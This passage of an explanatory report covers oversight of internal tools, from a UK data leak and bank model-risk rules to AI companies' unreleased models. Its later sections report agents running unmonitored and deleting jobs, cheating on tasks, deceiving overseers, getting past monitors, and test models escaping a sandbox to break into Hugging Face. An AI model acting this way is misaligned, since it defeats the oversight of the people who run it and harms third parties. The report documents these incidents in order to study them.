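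Most of the cost came from the decision to relocate people, and it is unclear how much danger the leak had added. Paul Rimmer, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the policy in 2025, thought being in the file was unlikely on its own to make someone a target. He called the scheme an "extremely significant intervention" for a "potentially limited net additional risk". The Defence Committee considered the review fair but did not treat it as final, because other witnesses had described continued attacks on Afghans with links to Britain.

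Academics have linked 49 deaths to the leak, according to Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026). Its headline calls these deaths "confirmed", which is too strong. Many of the people in the file were already in danger because of their work, so it is hard to show that the Taliban used the leak to find any particular victim.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The MoD asked the High Court for an injunction to stop journalists from reporting the leak. On 1 September 2023, the court went further and granted a "super-injunction", which also banned them from revealing that the order existed. It stayed in force until 15 July 2025.

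The court had accepted the ministry's argument that the Taliban would very probably obtain the file if they heard about it. Secrecy therefore gave the government time to move people to safety, and 3,383 people had arrived through the new scheme by June 2025. The government also faced some independent scrutiny. Judges reviewed the order several times, and security-cleared barristers could represent parties excluded from hearings. The Information Commissioner's Office oversaw the ministry's internal investigation, although it said the order and the secret material prevented it from running its own.

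But secrecy kept almost everyone else from finding out. Ministers did not tell Parliament, even though the court had noted that the order did not restrict what MPs could say there. The ministry also left the leak out of its annual report for 2023–24. Meanwhile, the planned secret scheme grew from about 200 applicants and their families to about 3,000 applicants, or 24,000 people in all. Officials later told the National Audit Office that the need for secrecy had made it harder to manage the resettlement schemes as a single programme.

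Most of the people in the file could not take precautions because they did not know about the leak. The MoD notified those it could contact on the day the order ended, two weeks after the main scheme closed to new applicants. It did not tell them which of their details had leaked.

The Defence Committee concluded that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but that it lasted far too long. A High Court judge had ruled in May 2024 that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling the following month. It is hard to say how many people, if any, the order protected. Rimmer's findings do not prove that the original fears were unreasonable, because the file may have been more useful to the Taliban in 2023 than in 2025.

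The ministry could have questioned those fears sooner, however. It commissioned Rimmer's review 16 months after the order began, while the leak was still secret. Secrecy limited whom Rimmer could consult but did not prevent an independent review.

### People who could not check

Knight Capital's shareholders paid for most of the damage its router did, so the firm had a strong reason to check the router. PHE and the MoD had weaker financial reasons to check their spreadsheets, because much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on other people. Those people could not change supplier, keep backups or demand an audit, as a company's customers might. Afghans who wanted to come to Britain, for example, had to give the ministry their details and had no say in where it stored those details.

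The outsiders had to rely on regulators and Parliament to check for them, which was slow. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the MoD £350,000 for the September 2021 leak only in 2023, after the much larger second leak had happened. It did not fine the ministry for the second leak. In August 2025, the ministry disclosed that the unit handling Afghan applications had had 49 data breaches in four years, seven of them serious enough to report to the regulator.

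The wider problem of poor data handling in government continues. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government was not meeting the security standards needed to prevent further massive data breaches. In October, the government declined to name the departments and public bodies that had yet to adopt basic data-handling practices, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

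## How banks and the British government brought internal models under review

Rule-makers have paid much more attention to internal tools that produce estimates, such as JPMorgan's risk spreadsheets, than to tools that only store and transfer records, such as the two government spreadsheets that harmed outsiders. In the early 2010s, US bank regulators and the British government each set out how estimating tools should be checked by people who had not built them. These rules are the main precedent for governing tools that no customer uses. They are sensible as written, but there is little public evidence on how many errors they prevent, and auditors found in 2022 that British departments often did not follow the British rules.

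### What US regulators asked of banks in 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers both spreadsheets and large computer systems, whether the bank built or bought them.

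The regulators were worried about models with mistakes in them, but also about sound models in the wrong job. A model that predicts losses on ordinary home loans quite well may be badly wrong about loans to property developers. They told banks to:

- keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired, including each model's purpose, any limits on its use and the people responsible for it
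- have each model validated by people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in its approval
- review every model at least once a year, and validate it again after any important change
- put the most effort into models that could do the most harm.

The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose objections the head of trading can ignore lacks influence.

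The regulators did not expect a model's users to challenge it enough, because users are less likely to question a result that helps them, as JPMorgan's traders showed a year later.

### One spreadsheet from registration to re-review

Suppose an analyst at a US bank builds a spreadsheet to estimate how much the bank will lose next year on $2 billion of loans to hotels. The analyst expects 3% of the loans to default and the bank to lose 40% of the money in each default. The spreadsheet multiplies the three numbers and gives an expected loss of $24 million. Under the 2011 guidance, its progress might look like this:

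1. The analyst registers the spreadsheet in the bank's inventory, with its purpose, its data sources and the name of its owner. The risk department gives it a high priority because the figure will go into the bank's accounts.
2. The analyst writes down how the spreadsheet works and tests it with extreme inputs. If every loan defaults, for example, the answer should be $800 million.
3. A reviewer from another department works through some of the calculations by hand and checks the data against the original loan records. The formulas are correct, but the 3% default rate is an average from years without a recession. Including a recession raises it to 5%, and the expected loss to $40 million.
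4. The reviewer runs the corrected spreadsheet on past years that the analyst did not use, and compares its estimates with what the bank really lost.
5. The reviewer approves the spreadsheet for hotel loans only, and gives the owner six months to replace a step in which staff copy data by hand. If the problems had been serious, the reviewer could have refused approval.
6. A year later, the bank has lost $70 million on these loans. The reviewer finds that it has started lending to new hotels, which default more often. The analyst rebuilds the spreadsheet, and it goes back to step 3.

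The reviewer found the problem with the spreadsheet by asking whether the default rate suited its purpose. Checking only the formulas would have turned up nothing wrong. The guidance expects reviewers to do both kinds of check, though even a careful reviewer will miss some errors, as happened in Panko's experiments.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its successor, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), keeps the idea of effective challenge but is looser in several ways:

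- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It covers only "complex" methods, and excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.
- It has no yearly minimum for reviews, and lets each bank decide how often to validate a model.
- It accepts that a bank may have an urgent need to use a model before validating it, in which case the bank should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.
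- Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices.

A bank might now leave the hotel spreadsheet out of its inventory because multiplying three numbers is simple arithmetic. A narrower definition is reasonable, since reviewers' time is limited and fully validating every small spreadsheet would waste most of it. But simplicity is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. JPMorgan's risk model would still count as complex, yet its error was simple arithmetic, dividing by a sum instead of an average.

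The new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It still applies to other AI models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect banks to choose suitable controls themselves. A trade-press opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (American Banker, 2026), objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own.

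A system's novelty is usually a reason to check it more. The regulators may have thought their methods would not work on these systems, since a chatbot's paragraphs are harder to compare with actual losses than forecasts are. Still, excluding these systems leaves a gap in the guidance just as banks are starting to use them.

The gap may be temporary. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) said that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Supervisors may already be asking individual banks about it, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The OCC and the Federal Reserve did not comment.

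### The Bank of England's wider definition

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), is part of the Bank of England. Its statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023), took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to work out how much capital they need.

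Much of SS1/23 resembles the 2011 US guidance, including the model inventory and independent validation. But the PRA's definition of a model also covers those whose output is not a number, and it wants banks to consider treating complex rule-based programs similarly if they affect important decisions. The PRA also says banks should test other calculation tools, including those staff build for themselves, to make sure they work and people use them correctly.

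| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | Included if it applies a theory or assumptions to make an estimate | Excluded | Tested, even if it is not a model |
| Rule-based software | Included on the same condition | Excluded unless a theory underlies it | Full review considered if complex and important |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included if it meets the definition |
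| How often to review a model | At least once a year | The bank decides | Depends on the model's tier |

Under SS1/23, banks sort models into tiers based on both how much depends on them and how complex they are. For newer technologies, a bank may also consider how hard the model is to explain. One senior manager must take responsibility for the whole system, and the bank must assess itself against the principles every year. The results go to the bank's board, but the PRA sees them only if it asks.

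The US regulators narrowed their approach, but the PRA has not. In the same month as the US revision, it told banks covered by SS1/23 to apply the statement's principles when assessing the models they use for stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis. It explained in *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026) that this would remove a duplicate self-assessment. It also clarified that a bank does not have to meet the principles before getting permission to use its own capital models.

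### The rail franchise and the AQuA Book

The British government began reviewing its own models after a competition for the contract to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed in 2012. Errors in the Department for Transport's models had contributed to bidders receiving incorrect information. The failings also led to a legal challenge to the models, according to Oldfield and Haig's *Analytical modelling and UK Government policy*. Rail companies had the money and the motive to bring such a challenge, which is probably not true of most people affected by a government model.

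That October, the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to find out how departments checked their models. His team asked each department to list every "business-critical" model, meaning one that drove major spending decisions, was essential to the department's plans, or could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage if it was wrong. As far as the team knew, nobody had collected this information systematically before.

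Departments listed just under 500 models. They reported that the developers or their colleagues had checked every one, and that professional model auditors had examined only about a third (Macpherson, *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models*, HM Treasury, 2013). A full audit is expensive and a simple model may not need one, so a third was not necessarily too few. The team did not judge whether the checks on any particular model were good enough.

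Macpherson made eight recommendations. Each business-critical model should have a single senior official responsible for it throughout its life. When officials use a model's results in advice to ministers, they should explain how much it has been checked, and say so if there was no time for proper checks. Each department's annual report should confirm that it has a suitable system for checking models. Macpherson also stressed that analysts need to be able to refuse to give an answer when they have too little time or data to make it reliable. One department held regular meetings at which every modeller had to describe a mistake and explain what had gone wrong.

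A working group set up after the review wrote the AQuA Book (short for Analytical Quality Assurance) in 2015. The latest edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), covers all analysis, not just models. It uses "shall" only for mandatory requirements, and one of these is that the analyst and the person who checks the work "shall be independent". How independent they need to be depends on how important and complex the work is. A colleague might be able to check a small calculation, while a risky and complicated model might need an external audit.

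The 2025 edition of the AQuA Book adds guidance on AI and other "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily understand. It also advises checking untried methods more than familiar ones. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance because it was new, but under the AQuA Book's approach, its novelty would be a reason to examine it more closely.

### Whether the reviews work

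Regulators had issued SR 11-7 nine months before JPMorgan's reviewers let the bank use its faulty risk model. Under the guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has fixed them. JPMorgan's reviewers were independent and had seen the weaknesses, so of the three things the regulators thought reviewers needed, they seem to have most clearly lacked influence.

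This case shows that a bank with a review process can still approve a bad model, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Successful reviews rarely become public, because a bank that catches a wrong formula before using it has no loss to explain. A fair test would count the serious errors reviewers found before approval and those discovered afterwards, and compare banks with stronger and weaker review. Banks should have much of this information in their inventories and validation reports, but outsiders generally can't see those.

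The available evidence on British banks is thin. In *UK deposit takers 2026 priorities*, the PRA told banks to prioritise fixing any shortcomings identified in their control of models. That suggests some banks were still falling short more than a year after SS1/23 took effect, but it does not show how many, or whether any lost money as a result.

There is even less evidence on cost. The US regulators said they revised their guidance in light of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but the OCC's bulletin has no figures for what banks spent reviewing models or saved by catching errors. Without them, it is hard to say whether the old guidance was too strict.

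Much more is known about the British government's models, because the National Audit Office examines departments and does not answer to ministers. *Financial modelling in government* (National Audit Office, 2022) surveyed 17 departments and looked closely at 12 models in four of them. A second analyst often reviewed a model before anyone used it, but usually worked in the same team as the first. Some models lacked technical guides or records of the checks. Departments usually presented a single best estimate and did little analysis of how wrong it might be.

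The auditors also found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that one department used for its 2020–21 accounts. Eight years after Macpherson's review, nobody had independently verified either model beforehand. The department corrected the figures before publishing its accounts, so the errors were not losses. But they are good evidence that an outsider can find large errors that a model's owners have missed, and that a rule requiring independent checks does not ensure that they happen.

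The government's own assessments have been more favourable. The working group that produced the AQuA Book found that all departments had made progress since the review. In 2014, the Government Actuary's Department checked how well 19 departments were following Macpherson's recommendations by reading their annual reports. Its follow-up, *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years*, describes this approach as objective. Annual reports can show whether departments say they check their models, but they are poor evidence of how good the checks are. The 2025 AQuA Book likewise says that assurance has become "part of the fabric of good practice". Practice may well have improved since the auditors' report, but the AQuA Book is not an independent source on its own success.

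Part of the problem may be that, as far as the auditors could find, no single body was responsible for keeping the guidance up to date and making sure that departments followed it. The Analysis Function, the government's professional network for analysts, received £1.3 million in 2020–21. It prepared a bid for £4.9 million for the following year to cover all its work, not just modelling, but the Treasury never reviewed the bid because the scope of that year's spending review had changed.

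Departments also used at least six definitions of a business-critical model. Their registers listed 962 such models by 2022, almost twice as many as in 2013, but the differing definitions make it impossible to tell how much of the increase was real. A department with a narrow definition can keep a model out of the system altogether, much as a US bank can now keep out a simple spreadsheet.

Government guidance says that openness about models should be the norm, which would let outsiders do some of the checking. But only nine of the 17 departments had published a register of their business-critical models since 2013, and only four of those registers had been updated since January 2017. The auditors looked for public information on a sample of 75 models and found none for 45 of them.

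## How AI companies use their own unreleased models

British departments have at least published some lists of their important models. Outsiders learn about the models inside AI companies mostly from reports the companies choose to publish, and from a few evaluators they have let in. Much of the detail concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has described its internal use at length and was the first company to let an outsider stress-test its monitoring from the inside. More of its failures are public as a result, but its controls are not necessarily worse than its competitors'.

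### What the models do

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had by 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff were using two of them "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. One was Mythos 5, which a few trusted partners could also use. The other, which Anthropic calls "Model 2", was somewhat more capable, and the company had no plans to release it.

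Claude models also check the work of other AI systems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the company's report, describes how the models review changes to Anthropic's code, read other agents' records for signs of misbehaviour, and screen training tasks for any that might teach a model to seek power.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to company figures cited by Tom's Hardware (2026), the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier.

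### How much faster the research goes

Writing eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If coding took up half of a researcher's week and became eight times faster, the same work would take 56% of a week, so the researcher would get about 1.8 times as much done. Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, estimated the gain from coding agents at Anthropic with several economic models, and every estimate was more than twofold (Kwa 2026). The estimates rely on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

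Researchers' own estimates are often higher. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers said that the model Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and they later said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the size of these gains because METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

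A randomised trial would normally settle the question, but METR (2026) reported in February that its trials had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how fast the models themselves are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

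Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on an estimate of roughly double but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that extra computing power does not explain the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is actually three times as fast, AI alone would have made it 2.6 times as fast.

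Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In August, it reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. In the private version of the same report, the company was less sure, calling it "plausible" that it had exceeded a factor of two overall (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

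The public can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

### How far ahead the internal models are

In July 2026, Anthropic's best internal model, Model 2, led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on the company's capabilities index. Mowshowitz equates that to about a month of progress but suspects this is an underestimate. The lead was larger on a test of diagnosing technical problems that had come up inside Anthropic, where Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

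Internal and public models also differ in their safeguards. The publicly released Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic blocks it from high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A customer who tests Fable 5 will therefore see only part of what the model can do without those blocks.

By November, the gap had apparently grown. In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

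Nobody has published a figure for this larger gap, and a good one may be hard to produce. In August, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes, from tests of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

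### What the agents have permission to do

Agents inside AI companies can usually use the same tools as the employee who runs them, as Kiro could at Amazon. These include tools for starting jobs on the company's cloud computers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). It adds that most people who use agents at technology companies let them work without stopping for approval, though AI companies may be more careful.

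Access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that would let someone run a copy elsewhere, is more restricted. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access. Google planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind.

Anthropic's August report describes a case that combined broad permissions with missing oversight. An employee whose AI use the monitoring system did not cover gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents skipped permission checks and ran unmonitored. Like Knight Capital's old trading function, these instructions had stayed in place after people stopped thinking about them. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, and then they shut it down. If it had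 not broken anything, it might have run for much longer.

Agents can also make the kind of mistake that took down Amazon's S3. When someone asked Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped every evaluation job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. This is from jc-aiwiki's summary of the model's system card, the company's description of the model and its test results.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

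*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published by METR in May 2026, examines whether agents inside AI companies could do something much worse than delete jobs by accident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

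METR asked whether agents could start what it calls a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own and no person has approved this or knows about it. It split the evidence into three parts, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises:

- **Means:** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as it was cheap to check their progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.
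- **Motive:** When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish it or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** Companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and it was possible to disable or fool it.

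METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

The agents were mostly trying to finish their tasks. 80,000 Hours describes an agent that was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted that only its answers would be scored, then searched online for a free model and used that instead. A similar agent with access to a company's cloud might start extra jobs there to finish its task. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

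"Small" means roughly enough computing power to run one copy of a leading model. To keep even that running for weeks, the agents would have to avoid notice in billing records, network logs and the transcripts of their own reasoning. One mistake could expose them, and in METR's tests they made obvious mistakes. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have noticed almost immediately. Monitors can read the written reasoning in which a model does most of its planning. The researcher expected Anthropic to catch a badly misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most.

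The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but METR is frank about its limits:

- A company could withdraw at any time before approving the release of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
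- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR needs good relations with the companies to do this work, and it acknowledges that this influenced some of its decisions.

The finding also dates quickly, since METR expected agents to become capable of more robust rogue deployments within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second cross-company report seems to have appeared by early December. Its later work has covered single companies. In July and August, for example, a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR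 and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

### How Anthropic controls its agents

Anthropic reviews a new model before most staff can use it as an agent. It kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real staff requests to the model. Anthropic introduced Model 2 first in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes these reviews but notes that they are much shorter than those before a public release and rely mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model. If the greatest danger comes from internal use, the main review should arguably happen before that use begins.

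Once a model is in use, Anthropic relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. Older Claude models read the reasoning and actions of most employees' agents after the fact. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers look at about 50 of the remaining alerts a week. In August, the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive computers.

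This kind of monitoring also depends on a model's written reasoning reflecting how it actually reaches its decisions. Anthropic tries not to grade this reasoning during training, because grading could train the model to produce reasoning that scores well. But it found that errors exposed the reasoning to the grader in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the errors made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

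Some controls are preventive. Anthropic runs its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or with automatic blocks on risky actions, and a model reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In the spring of 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) also describes checks on training. By spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, so in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of the tasks, such as ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. In some cases, automatic monitors had flagged a faulty task, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Similarly, JPMorgan's reviewers had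 the right information about the bank's risk model but let people use it anyway.

The same document admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in which they were mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic found out only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own test models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

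That search turned up three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review thus helped uncover an incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

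In another case, an "internal use" label switched off a safeguard. Anthropic pays contractors to give feedback on its models' answers. Some contractors' conversations carried an internal-use flag, so they ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. There were 133 million such exchanges, involving about 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rates the risk of its models helping to produce such weapons as low, but worries that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

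Most of these controls are voluntary. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has complained that one of its safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs flexibility.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret and that the misalignment it knows about causes little expected harm. It also argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would probably have been discovered already, and that the company would probably limit the damage from a model that is misaligned only in particular situations.

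The previous rating was "very low". Anthropic says it changed the rating because of greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in security tests. According to The Next Web, the company maintains that its arguments probably still support the old rating.

METR responded on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability is a reasonable basis for accepting the risk now, but it would no longer hold once the models became more capable, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly.

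The reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment confidently. They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

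METR had reached a similarly split verdict in the spring on Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The report drew on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

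In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw the access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

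US bank regulators wanted reviewers to have the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. METR clearly has the competence, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the speed-up study. It has much less influence than a bank supervisor, because it can publish criticism but can't stop Anthropic from using a model.

Outsiders may also have too few public safety claims to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, argues that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants outsiders to investigate those questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

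### What employees fear

Some people who work with the unreleased models are more worried than the official ratings suggest. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

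The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of two large workforces. But in September, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly raised the same worry, quoting Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

The employees' most important claim for monitoring is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking them. In the spring, METR found that the strongest models still needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, which was one of its main grounds for expecting monitoring to work. Both accounts could be right, because the models have changed since March and written reasoning can be misleading. If the employees are right, companies can rely less on monitoring, which already had gaps.

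The same article describes a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but would also remove the customers and independent researchers who might notice faults. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used models itself. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

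## How OpenAI's internal test models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI ran the test without most of the safeguards it applies to its products, and its staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

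Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they could install software through an internal server called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet so it could download packages.

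About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems and to cooperate with other agents, and only a few employees used it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR, they soon worked out how to calculate the right answers, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

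### Three warnings before the break-in

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
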